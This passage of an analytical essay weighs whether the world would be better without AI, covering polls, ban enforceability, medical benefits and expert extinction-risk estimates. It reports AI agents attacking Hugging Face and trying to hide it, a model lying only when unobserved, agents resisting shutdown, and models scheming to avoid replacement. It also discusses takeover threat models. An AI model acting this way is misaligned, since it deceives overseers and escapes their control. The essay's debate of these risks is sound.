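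None of these questions is about whether people wish AI had never existed. The closest is a British one from YouGov about generative AI, the kind that produces text, pictures and other content. TechRadar's *It's not just you* reports that 42 percent of British adults would get rid of it entirely if they could, while 22 percent were undecided. Among people aged 18 to 24, 55 percent would get rid of it and 27 percent would not. Yet half the country uses it every week, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*. The question differs from Hinton's counterfactual because getting rid of generative AI now would leave other kinds of AI in place and wouldn't undo the changes it has already caused. Someone might also want it gone because of fake pictures or lost jobs without ever having thought about superintelligence.

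Britain and the US aren't typical of the world, either. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones. A ban that required many governments to agree would need support from some of those countries too.

Safety might not be enough to win the public's consent in the US. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes a Blue Rose Research poll of slightly more than 2,000 Americans, who did not find Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia desirable, even though those visions assume that the technology works. If the finding holds up, scientists could satisfy the statement's first condition and the public could still withhold the consent required by the second.

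### Correcting AI as it develops

Many critics of Yudkowsky and Soares's book think people will find and fix AI's faults as they appear, as they have with other technologies. *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review in Understanding AI, says the weakest link in the book's argument is the claim that a superintelligence could become powerful enough to kill everyone. The reviewer thinks Yudkowsky and Soares overestimate how much AI will transform the world and "dramatically underestimate how easy it will be for humans to maintain control".

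This argument has some merit. Intelligence alone doesn't supply factories, money or legal authority. An AI that wanted to take over would need a lot of physical work from people or machines that people own, and each step would give somebody a chance to notice. If AI improves gradually, its failures should also grow gradually, so engineers will have many small disasters to learn from before they face a large one.

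Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that fixing a system that can't resist correction is poor preparation for fixing one that can. A company that punishes a model for lying may get an honest model, or one that lies only when nobody can catch it. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 offers some support to each side. People discovered the attack and it caused no catastrophe, as the critics would expect, but the agents had tried to hide what they had done, and more capable agents might have hidden it better.

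The objection undermines the book's certainty more than the case for a ban. Someone who thinks gradual correction has a four-in-five chance of success has good reason to reject the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but still sees a one-in-five chance of irreversible failure and may well want to sign the statement.

### Whether a ban would hold

The other common objection is that a ban would stop only the developers who obeyed it, which would give the lead to the least careful one. Ortutay and Sanders report that Donald Trump has resisted slowing AI down because he fears China would gain an advantage, even though some leaders of frontier AI companies have called for a slowdown.

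Supporters of a ban reply that compliance could be checked. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which very few factories can make, in buildings that use as much electricity as a city. Inspectors could count the chips and find the buildings more easily than they could find a secret laboratory where scientists work on paper. Countries have held back from some dangerous technologies before, with mixed success.

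They also have a reply about the race itself. The thesis of the book covers superintelligence built by anyone, anywhere, so the country that wins the race dies with the losers. How much this helps depends on how much of the argument governments believe. Suppose two rival countries are each deciding whether to build superintelligence. Leaving things as they are is worth 50 to each of them, winning the race is worth 100, living under the winner is worth 20, and extinction is worth nothing. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. To keep the sum simple, the risk of extinction is the same whether one of them builds or both do. The expected value for one country is then:

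| What happens | If the risk is 20 percent | If the risk is 60 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries stop | 50 | 50 |
| It builds and its rival stops | 80 | 40 |
| Both countries build | 48 | 24 |
| It stops and its rival builds | 16 | 8 |

At a risk of 20 percent, each country does better by building superintelligence no matter what its rival does, so both end up with 48 when they could have had 50. A treaty would need penalties, because each side would be tempted to cheat. At 60 percent, a country that trusts its rival to stop does better by stopping too, so reliable inspections might be enough. At 10 percent, both countries would rather race, for 54 each, and wouldn't want a treaty. These values are invented, and different ones would move the boundaries between these cases, but a ban becomes easier to keep as governments grow more afraid of superintelligence. A government that held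 Hinton's estimate could be in the range where a treaty is worth having but hard to enforce.

Voters seem less worried about losing the AI race than Trump is. In a Fox News poll, 8 in 10 registered voters preferred a careful approach to AI development, while 2 in 10 wanted rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Public support for caution would make it easier for an American president to sign a treaty, but it wouldn't ensure that China complied. Engineers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer chips, so inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller sites.

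## The position that a world without AI would be worse

An effective ban on AI would also deprive people of any benefits AI would have brought. Optimists think that loss would be enormous, mainly because AI might cure diseases. Some also think the danger is tiny, but a person can expect large benefits without believing that. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and often warns about the risks, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that "most people are underestimating just how radical the upside of AI could be", and that most people underestimate the risks too.

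### Where "radical abundance" comes from

Hinton's phrase for the good outcome, "radical abundance", is also the title of a book by K. Eric Drexler, an engineer who helped found the field of nanotechnology. Drexler used it for the results of atomically precise manufacturing. Ordinary factories cut, melt and mould material in bulk, whereas *Radical Abundance* (Drexler, 2013) described machines that would build things by putting atoms exactly where a design specifies.

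Goods would become cheap partly because the ingredients are common. The Space Review's *The coming era of atomically precise manufacturing and its implications for space* explains that this kind of manufacturing could use carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and hydrogen instead of the rarer materials manufacturers now need. Oxford Martin School's *Radical Abundance*, a summary of Drexler's talk about his book, describes high-performance solar arrays that cost no more than cardboard and aluminium foil. He also expected the change to fundamentally disrupt the economy, and Publishers Weekly's review, *Radical Abundance*, notes that he didn't try to describe a utopia. Thirteen years later, no factory makes solar arrays this way. Solar panels have become much cheaper through ordinary mass production.

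Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was using the phrase "radical abundance" about AI by 2025. In Lifeboat Foundation's *Artificial intelligence could end disease, lead to “radical abundance”*, he pairs it with an end to disease. He went into more detail in a podcast interview covered by Lichtenberg (2026), in *Google’s Nobel-winning AI leader sees a ‘renaissance’ ahead*. Hassabis said that within 10 or 15 years AI would bring a "new golden era of discovery", with personalised treatments, cures for major diseases, and new materials that make fusion or solar power plentiful. Eventually, he said, people would travel to the stars. He has at times given a bolder timeline for space travel. Wilkins (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*, reported him saying that it could begin in 2030.

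Drexler promised cheap goods from one kind of machine, so chemists could argue about whether the machine was possible. Hassabis promises that AI will make discovery cheap, and expects the discoveries to supply everything else. His version is harder to refute, because if fusion disappoints, AI might still find a better solar cell. It also leaves more work to do afterwards, because a cheap solar array is already a product, whereas somebody still has to test a newly discovered drug, manufacture it and get it to patients. Abundance doesn't determine who receives the gains either. Hassabis's list of wonders leaves open which transformations people want, and Cave (2026), in *Principles for a New Utopianism*, an essay for Google DeepMind's own institute, argues that people must decide this.

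### Lives lost to delay

Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. Suppose AI leads to treatments that prevent a tenth of those deaths, and that they arrive five years earlier than they would have without it. They would prevent 5 million deaths over those five years, and delaying AI by five years would lose that benefit. Never developing AI could lead to far more deaths, because human researchers might take many decades to find some treatments, or never find them. Amodei guessed that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10.

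The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the harshest version of this argument in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023). He wrote that slowing AI down would cost lives, and that allowing deaths AI could have prevented was "a form of murder". ChatGPT was less than a year old, so his argument relied almost entirely on benefits that AI was expected to bring.

The accusation of murder depends on equating failing to save someone with killing them, which most people and most legal systems don't do. But Hinton was comparing how well off people would be with and without AI, not assigning blame. If a patient would die for lack of a drug in one history and survive in the other, that difference counts in the comparison whoever is at fault. The argument from delay is therefore stronger as a reply to Hinton than as an accusation against regulators.

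The number of lives AI saves depends on what delays cures. Hassabis thinks that moving drug discovery from the laboratory to computer simulation could make it 1,000 times more efficient. If a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test, discovering it 1,000 times faster would cut the total from twelve years to just over eight, because testing would take as long as before. AI could help more by choosing better candidates, since roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. It would help much less with malaria and tuberculosis, which kill many people even though doctors already know how to prevent or treat them.

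The argument also depends on the danger being small, and optimists disagree with Hinton about this much more than about medicine. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, told Bloomberg TV in September 2026 that extinction warnings were "much more science fiction than science". Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, adds that in 2023 Ng put the chance of AI causing human extinction at roughly one in 10 million over a century. With about 8 billion people alive, that is an expected 800 deaths, fewer than cancer causes in an hour. A 10 percent chance, the bottom of Hinton's range, is an expected 800 million deaths, as many as cancer causes in 80 years. Someone who accepts Ng's estimate will find almost any delay indefensible. Jensen Huang puts the chance of doomsday at zero, according to Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for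 ulterior reasons’*.

Ng attributes much of the disagreement with him to commercial motives. He told a US Senate forum in 2023 that large companies exaggerate the danger to get rules that would "pull up the ladder" against newcomers. In a letter in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025), he added that some entrepreneurs use the supposed dangers to attract investors, and that exaggerated fear does harm. Some companies may well behave like this, but it is a poor explanation of Hinton's view, since he left Google before he began warning people and accuses its competitors of greed. Optimists have commercial interests too, since Huang sells the chips that AI runs on and Hassabis runs one of the laboratories that would produce the golden era. Amodei said one reason Anthropic hadn't talked more about AI's benefits was the risk of sounding like a propagandist.

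### Dangers that AI might reduce

A world without AI would still have disasters. Andreessen included pandemics among the causes of death that AI could deal with. AI systems could detect outbreaks early by monitoring hospital records and sewage, and others could design vaccines or search for drugs that work against whole families of viruses. If AI prevented a catastrophe, a world without it would look much less attractive.

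Faster design would probably have done little to speed up the arrival of Covid-19 vaccines. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorise the vaccine until December. Trials and manufacturing took most of that time. AI might shorten those too, for example by predicting which vaccines will fail, but regulators would still need results from people who had received the vaccine.

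AI could also make pandemics more likely. Constantin notes that the European Union's AI Act lists lower barriers to biological weapons among the risks of the most capable models. The knowledge that helps researchers design a vaccine overlaps with the knowledge needed to design a more dangerous virus. Attackers don't have to wait for clinical trials, but defenders can prepare in public and with far more money. Nobody can say with much confidence which side gains more.

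AI also can't remove more extinction risk than exists. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and about 1 in 10 from AI. He defines an existential catastrophe as one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. On those figures, an AI that prevented every such pandemic would remove about 3 percentage points of risk, while AI itself added 10. The numbers are guesses, and a reader who shares Ng's view of AI would reverse the result. But a pandemic can kill millions of people without threatening extinction, as Covid-19 did, so the case for AI as a defence against pandemics is strongest when it is judged by deaths prevented rather than by extinction risk.

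### What AI has delivered so far

The best-established benefit to science is AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of small molecules whose folded shape largely determines what it does in the body. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years, while AlphaFold predicts it from the order of the molecules in the chain. Lichtenberg reports that DeepMind has used AlphaFold on over 200 million proteins and that more than 3 million researchers use the results. In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, an essay about his work at DeepMind, Kohli (2026) calls problems of this kind "root node" bottlenecks because solving one allows progress on many others.

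AlphaFold has changed how biologists work, which is a real benefit even though predicting a protein's shape does not by itself cure anyone. Hassabis is trying to use it to develop medicines at Isomorphic Labs, a Google spin-off. In February 2026 the company's cancer drugs were still preclinical, meaning they had not yet been tested in patients, and it hoped to begin human trials by the end of the year.

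Another company, Insilico Medicine, has got further with rentosertib, a drug it is developing for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which progressively scars the lungs. According to PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial*, an AI program called PandaOmics identified a protein, TNIK, for a drug to block, and another, Chemistry42, designed a molecule to block it.

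An early trial in China compared three dosing schedules with a placebo over 12 weeks. Doctors measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can blow out after the deepest possible breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the highest once-daily dose and fell by 20.3 in the placebo group. People with this disease normally lose lung capacity, so a gain is striking. But only 71 patients took part, roughly 18 in each group, and a few unusual patients can shift the average of a group that small quite a lot. Particle.news' *AI-Designed Rentosertib Improves Lung Function in Phase IIa IPF Trial* reports that several patients suffered liver injury.

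The Phase 3 trial, the large test that normally comes before approval, should settle much of this. It will compare rentosertib with a placebo in about 320 patients, each for a year. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) reports that Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told journalists the drug would be the first of its kind if it beat standard care and showed "a disease modifying effect". Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the start of the trial on 7 July, so full results can't arrive before the second half of 2027. Many people with the disease die within three to five years of diagnosis. For someone diagnosed today, a year's delay could easily matter, and so could the possibility that the drug doesn't work.

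*AI Meets IPF*, an account of the earlier trial, describes rentosertib as the first drug with both a target and a design discovered by AI to show promise at that stage. Even a drug this advanced is still awaiting its decisive test, so nearly all the cures in the argument from delay are still only possibilities.

Testing may hold up other sciences as well. AI agents could soon propose hypotheses and design experiments in large numbers, and someone will have to find out which ideas are right. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, treats checking AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and funders.

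Science can speed up even while its backlog of untested ideas grows. A laboratory might think of ten hypotheses a month and test all ten. If AI doubled the number of ideas to 20 but raised the number of tests only to 12, the backlog would grow by eight a month, but the laboratory would test a fifth more hypotheses than before and could choose the most promising. Progress would still increase by much less than the number of ideas.

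AI may also affect which ideas scientists pursue. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that individual scientists gain from using AI while research as a whole covers a narrower range of topics. One plausible reason is that AI works best where data is already plentiful. If so, patients with a rare, little-studied disease might gain little from the overall speedup in research.

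AI has progressed much faster in mathematics, where tests are plentiful because a computer can check a proof line by line. MIT Technology Review's *Google I/O showed how the path for AI-driven science is shifting* cites an OpenAI model that disproved a major conjecture.

That result shows that AI can now solve problems people couldn't. This makes the promises about medicine more believable than when Andreessen wrote his essay, though the result hasn't yet helped hospital patients.

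### Would narrower systems have been enough?

Much of the best evidence for AI in medicine comes from narrow systems, which do one kind of task and which hardly anyone fears will take over. AlphaFold predicts protein structures but can't write text, so it couldn't persuade anyone not to switch it off. The programs that found rentosertib were also specialised. People who oppose superintelligence can therefore argue that humanity could have had most of these gains without developing anything close to it.

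Drexler has defended a version of this view. In a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he argued that a large collection of AI services, each built for a limited task, could give people very advanced abilities without a single agent that pursues goals of its own. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, is optimistic about AI but also wants limits. In November 2025 he proposed a "humanist superintelligence" that would tend to work on particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, and would not have unlimited autonomy. A year later, in *On the Eve of Abundance*, which Microsoft published in The Humanist Review, he and the historian Yuval Noah Harari discussed whether much greater intelligence would help people understand themselves or make the world harder to understand.

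Optimists reply that general systems now produce many of the results. MIT Technology Review describes companies moving resources from specialised scientific tools to general agents, and the OpenAI model that disproved the conjecture was general-purpose. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told an audience at an International Monetary Fund meeting in October 2026 to expect rapid change. In *Import AI 477* (2026), which includes the speech, he writes that AI is beginning to work at the frontier of science, "sometimes autonomously".

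General models help because they can read papers in several fields, write the code for an analysis and run a specialised program such as AlphaFold when they need one. They can also apply a method from one field to another, as an AI did with the Erdős conjecture that delighted Hinton in the spring. A world that had allowed only narrow systems would have lost these abilities, and the loss would have grown through 2026.

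But today's frontier models are general without being superintelligent. The optimists' reply is therefore a good answer to someone who would have allowed only tools like AlphaFold, but much weaker against someone who would stop at about the present level. Even OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman now want AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

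People who raise this objection also concede much of the optimists' position. Narrow systems are AI, so anyone who says they would have been enough already thinks some AI is better than none. Whether that person can also accept Hinton's remark depends on whether they take his "it" to include narrow systems.

Optimists can still say that the hardest problems, such as dementia and ageing, will need something more intelligent than any present model. They may be right, since nobody has solved those problems without it. But researchers would have to test a more intelligent system's ideas, and it would help them most by making the tests faster or showing which ones they could safely skip.

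## How much weight the 10 to 20 percent estimate can bear

The chance that AI kills everyone affects how much a cure for dementia counts in AI's favour. The best-known estimate of that chance is Hinton's 10 to 20 percent, but he hasn't always given it for the same outcome or the same number of years.

### What the number refers to

In March 2023 a CBS interviewer asked Hinton for the chance of AI wiping out humanity. He laughed, said it was between "naught percent and 100 percent", and would add only that it was "not inconceivable". According to 凤凰网, he first gave a figure of about 10 percent that same year. These are his main answers since then:

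| Date | Estimate | Outcome | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 10 percent | Catastrophic consequences for humanity | Not given |
| December 2024, BBC radio | 10 to 20 percent | Extinction | 30 years |
| April 2025, CBS | 10 to 20 percent | AI taking control | Not given |
| August 2026, CNN | A "wild guess" | AI catastrophe | Not given |
| 9 September 2026, BBC Newsnight | About 10 percent | AI killing everyone | Ten years |
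| 13 October 2026, Guardian | 10 to 20 percent | AI wiping out humanity | Coming decades |
| 21 October 2026, El País | 1 percent | AI destroying "us" | Not given |

Hinton raised his estimate in December 2024 in reply to a question, not because of a new calculation. The BBC asked whether he had changed his mind about the one-in-ten chance, and he answered, "Not really, 10% to 20%." When the programme's guest editor, Sajid Javid, remarked that the number was going up, Hinton said, "If anything." Protothema's *Terrifying warning from the “godfather” of AI* put the 30-year span in its headline without this vagueness.

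The outcomes in the table differ greatly. An AI could take control and keep people alive, much as people keep animals. If the chance of a takeover were 15 percent and half of takeovers ended in extinction, the chance of extinction by that route would be 7.5 percent. Journalists have added other outcomes. In September 2026 the podcaster Ezra Klein asked Jensen Huang about Hinton's number, and Scribner's *Enough predictions* (2026) describes that number as the chance of "societal collapse", which people could recover from. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that Hinton gave a 20 percent chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years and warned that such numbers are "all just gut feelings".

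The time span matters just as much. In June 2026 Fortune (2026) was still reporting 10 to 20 percent within 30 years, and in September Hinton accepted about 10 percent within ten. If the risk stayed at 10 percent per decade, it would come to 27 percent over 30 years. His September answer was therefore gloomier than the one from 2024, although the number was the same or lower. The two answers are consistent only if most of the danger falls in the next ten years, which he may well believe. 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿* (2026) reports him saying on Newsnight that he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in ten or less.

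The 10 percent figure on Newsnight also came from someone else, an Anthropic researcher who had claimed that AI had a greater than 10 percent chance of killing everyone within a decade. When the presenter asked Hinton about that claim, he replied that 10 percent "seems not an unreasonable estimate to me", and that nobody really knew how to make a sensible one. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026) quotes that answer accurately but also describes him as putting the chance at *over* 10 percent.

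In remarks recorded in 2024, Hinton said he personally thought the risk was above 50 percent, but gave 10 to 20 percent to take account of people he knew who thought it was lower. This is reasonable, since disagreement from clever colleagues is some evidence that you're wrong. But it means the published estimate partly reflects other people's opinions. If he still thinks extinction is more likely than not, that is also hard to reconcile with his denial that he is a doomer.

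El País's figure of 1 percent doesn't match Hinton's other estimates. It isn't a mistake in the paper's English translation, because the Spanish headline, in El País' *Geoffrey Hinton, el padrino de la IA* (2026), has the same number. Hinton probably didn't change his mind either. Six weeks earlier he had told Newsnight that it would be silly to say 1 percent, and in November he told Channel 4 News that the chance was significant. Fortune reported in April 2025 that he put the risk at more than 1 percent and less than 99 percent. If he repeated that to El País in Tenerife, someone may have dropped the words "more than" from the headline. That is a guess, and he may have misspoken instead. One headline is weak evidence that he cut his estimate by a factor of ten in eight days.

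### Huang's attack and the bus

Huang told Klein that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong and that the 10 percent was "not grounded on science". He also called such predictions hurtful, because young people who expect AI to take their jobs might not bother with college.

Hinton had already conceded much of the point about science when, as Scribner notes, he told CNN in August that there wasn't enough evidence to calculate precise probabilities. But Huang's own estimate of the chance of doomsday is zero, and nobody has grounded that in science either. Zero is harder to defend than 10 to 20 percent, because it rules out every way AI might kill everyone, including ways nobody has thought of. Whether a forecast discourages students also has no bearing on whether it is true. Huang was less dismissive than he sounded. Constantin reports that in the same interview he said AI labs shouldn't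 ship systems they don't control.

Hinton answered in the Guardian on 13 October that he only wanted to convey that the risk was serious, not to predict anything specific. He said "you wouldn't get on the bus" if you heard it had a 10 percent chance of crashing.

This is a fair defence of using a rough number. A passenger doesn't need to know whether the chance of a crash is 5 percent or 20, because either is far worse than the risk of an ordinary bus journey. But if Hinton uses the number only to mean "serious", other people should be careful about using it in calculations. Any calculation of whether AI's benefits could justify its risks has to treat the number as a real probability, and he doesn't claim that it is one.

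The bus analogy fails because a passenger who stays off the bus can walk or wait for the next one, whereas giving up AI would mean giving up whatever treatments it would have produced. A patient with a fatal heart defect might sensibly accept an operation with a 10 percent chance of killing her. Whether AI is more like the bus or the operation depends on how bad things would be without it.

Individuals also can't opt out of this risk, since a person who never uses a chatbot would die in an AI catastrophe along with everyone else. This helps Hinton's case, because people usually accept much less risk from a company than they choose for themselves. Someone who rides a motorcycle every weekend, for example, can still object to a chemical plant next door.

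Anyone who heard that a bus had a 10 percent chance of crashing would also assume that a mechanic had looked at the brakes.

### No statistics and no tested theory

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider three ways of estimating a probability and argue that none of them works for extinction by AI.

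An insurer prices a car policy by counting how often similar drivers have crashed. Those drivers are its reference class. Superintelligence has no such class, so any estimate of the risk depends largely on which substitute people choose. If the class is new technologies, the risk looks tiny, because none has ever caused human extinction. If it is species that met a more capable competitor, the risk looks large, because many of them died out.

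The second way is to deduce the probability from a theory. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact large enough to wipe out humanity, even though they have never observed one, because their theory of how asteroids move has passed many tests. Hinton's argument about subgoals is a theory of a kind, and experiments in which models scheme to avoid replacement give it some support. But it only describes how a disaster could happen, and gives no way to calculate how likely one is.

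That leaves personal judgment, which can be very good when a forecaster gets regular feedback. If it rains on about a tenth of the days to which a weather forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of rain, her 10 percent forecasts are reliable. Rare disasters provide much less feedback. Suppose an event has a true chance of 1 percent, and two forecasters give it 1 percent and 10 percent. The Brier score, a standard scoring method, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event that doesn't happen as 0. If the event doesn't happen, the first forecaster's penalty is 0.0001 and the second's is 0.01, on a scale that goes up to 1. It would take many questions to expose the second forecaster's tenfold exaggeration, but human extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

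The same objections apply equally to low estimates. Andrew Ng's one in 10 million has no better foundation than Hinton's one in ten, and its precision makes it look more scientific than it is. Hinton says he worries because people have never made anything that may soon be smarter than they are. That is a good reason to avoid extreme estimates in either direction, but not a reason to prefer 10 percent to 3 or 30.

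### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor also have a positive view of where AI is going. *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades.

They distinguish between inventing a method, making products that use it, and people changing how they work, which is slow. Factory owners who first bought electric motors gained little from them. The big gains came about 40 years later, after owners had redesigned whole factories around many small motors instead of one large steam engine. Hospitals, courts and banks have further reasons to go slowly because their mistakes can kill or ruin people and regulators watch them. If AI spreads at a similar pace, society has time to notice problems and adapt.

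They also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that a clever system can do only what people let it do, and that people can restrict its access, monitor it and audit it. They want governments to focus on resilience, meaning the ability to limit damage and recover from it, and to avoid drastic measures that make sense only if AI is about to become superintelligent.

This is a much better answer to Hinton's fears about jobs than to his fear of losing control. Employers have to adopt AI before it can put people out of work, but an AI that escapes from its makers can do harm without anyone adopting it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 didn't depend on other organizations adopting them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that an attack short of catastrophe is the kind of failure to expect from a normal technology. They and Hinton would then disagree about whether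 attacks by much more capable agents would also stop short of catastrophe.

Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979 and now teaches at Stanford, is more dismissive. In October 2026 he told Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, that the public debate was "a real clown show". He said people fear that AI systems will come alive, realise that companies are exploiting them and decide to wipe out humanity, and he called this "complete and absolute nonsense". He compares chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite. He thinks AI agents are different, but he would rather people worried about cybersecurity and who is liable when a product does harm.

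Kaplan rejects a different story from Hinton's. Hinton's argument is about agents, and an agent can resist shutdown because it has a job to finish, without being alive or resenting anyone. Kaplan's concession that agents can do harm therefore matters more than his insult, "nonsense," which doesn't address how much harm they could do.

Kaplan also says that people with different interests are stirring up public fear. Ball goes further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calling AI-caused extinction a story the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. Hinton no longer works for the industry, but a milder version of the complaint applies to his number. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that leading figures in the field were backing the warning Newsnight put to Hinton. These people read one another's work and often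 know one another. If each of them adjusts towards what the others think, as Hinton said he did, ten experts who all say 10 percent provide much less evidence than ten who reached that figure independently.

### Why it is hard not to estimate

People who distrust these numbers can refuse to give one, but governments still have to decide what to do, and their decisions imply a judgement about how large the risk is. Suppose that compulsory safety tests cost £1 billion a year and halve the yearly chance of a disaster that would cost £1 trillion. The tests are worth buying if that chance is above 0.2 percent, because halving it then prevents more than £1 billion a year in expected losses. A government that rejects the tests as not worth the money is acting as if the chance were lower than that, even if its ministers have never discussed a probability.

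Hinton's range is precise enough for this decision. Spread evenly over 30 years, a 10 percent risk is about 0.35 percent a year and a 20 percent risk is about 0.74 percent, and the tests are worth buying at either rate. They aren't worth buying if the risk over 30 years is 1 percent, which is about 0.03 percent a year. The government therefore has to decide whether Hinton's estimate is too high by a factor of ten, but not whether 10 or 20 percent is the better figure.

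Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that governments should look for policies that help whatever the probability is. Better defences against hacking are useful even if no AI ever goes rogue, because criminals hack too. A permanent ban on advanced AI, however, has large, certain drawbacks and helps only if the danger is real, so a wild guess is a weak basis for one. This approach is sensible, but money for resilience is limited, and a minister choosing between a flood barrier and an AI inspectorate still needs some idea of how likely each disaster is.

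### What other experts estimate

AI Impacts, a research project that studies the future of AI, ran one of the largest surveys on the question in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts put three differently worded questions to randomly chosen groups of them. Each question asked for the probability of human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

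| Cause and time span in the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time span | 5 percent | 16.2 percent |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5 percent | 14.4 percent |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no time span | 10 percent | 19.4 percent |

The means are so much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. If five people answer 1, 2, 5, 5 and 80 percent, the median is 5 percent and the mean is 18.6. Hinton's range is above the typical researcher's answer but close to the mean. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 percent, so he is more worried than most of his field but not an outlier. The survey's outcome is broader than extinction, which makes his estimate look slightly closer to the field's than it is.

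The wording of the question affected the answers in a way that makes these numbers less reliable. Extinction caused by losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction caused by AI in any way, yet the median was twice as high for the group asked about losing control. The researchers surveyed probably found the disaster easier to imagine once the question described how it might happen. Only about 15 percent of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, so those who find the subject interesting may also be overrepresented.

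The 352 researchers in the project's first survey, in 2016, gave a median probability of 5 percent for an extremely bad long-run outcome such as human extinction. The median was 5 percent again in 2022, and it hardly moved between 2016 and 2023 even though AI improved enormously. Perhaps the researchers had expected most of that progress, or perhaps 5 percent is just what people say when they mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

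Professional forecasters have given much lower numbers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records on shorter-term questions about politics and economics). *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that the median AI specialist gave a 3 percent chance of AI causing extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, with prizes for persuasive ones, and ended up about as far apart as they started.

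The superforecasters have done badly on AI, which weakens the case for preferring their number because of their record. They gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did it in July 2025. That doesn't vindicate the specialists on extinction, though, because when the institute checked the tournament's short-term questions in 2025, it found no clear link between how accurate people had been and how much extinction risk they expected. All of these forecasts and surveys predate the AI agents of 2026, which might have raised or lowered the estimates.

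### Hinton's record as a forecaster

Hinton's most important prediction, that neural networks would work, was right, so Huang is wrong to claim that all of his predictions have failed. Hinton staked his career on neural networks for decades, and he told Swedish television in December 2024 that everybody else had called them "a ridiculous thing to study". In *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, Wright (2026) admits that he missed the power of Hinton's approach at the time.

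He has also made more specific forecasts that have at least partly come true. In May 2015 he told the Guardian that Google was close to building programs capable of natural conversation, and that computers might have something like common sense within a decade. ChatGPT appeared seven and a half years later. Its common sense is debatable, but he was right about conversation at a time when most chatbots were very poor. In October 2023 he told the American programme 60 Minutes that AI might well reason better than people within five years. With two years left, AI is already solving mathematical problems that people had failed to solve, though it still reasons badly about some things that a child finds easy.

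His worst miss was the 2016 forecast about medical scans. At a conference in Toronto he said that people should "stop training radiologists now", though he allowed that AI might need ten years, not five, to outperform them. Mousa (2025), in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, found that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology in 2025 and that radiologists earned an average of $520,000. Programs had become very good at spotting particular diseases in test images, but many did worse on scans from unfamiliar hospitals. Radiologists also spend much of their time on other work, such as talking to patients and colleagues, and faster reading led doctors to order more scans. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

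That is true, but anyone who had taken his advice would have made a shortage of doctors worse. He also made the kind of mistake Narayanan and Kapoor warn about, because he inferred what hospitals would do with a program from what it could do. *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get* (Ma, 2025) reported his forecast for 2026 from a CNN interview. He was right that AI would get even better. He also said it would gain the ability to "replace many other jobs", which is hard to score because an ability to replace workers doesn't show up in employment figures until employers use it.

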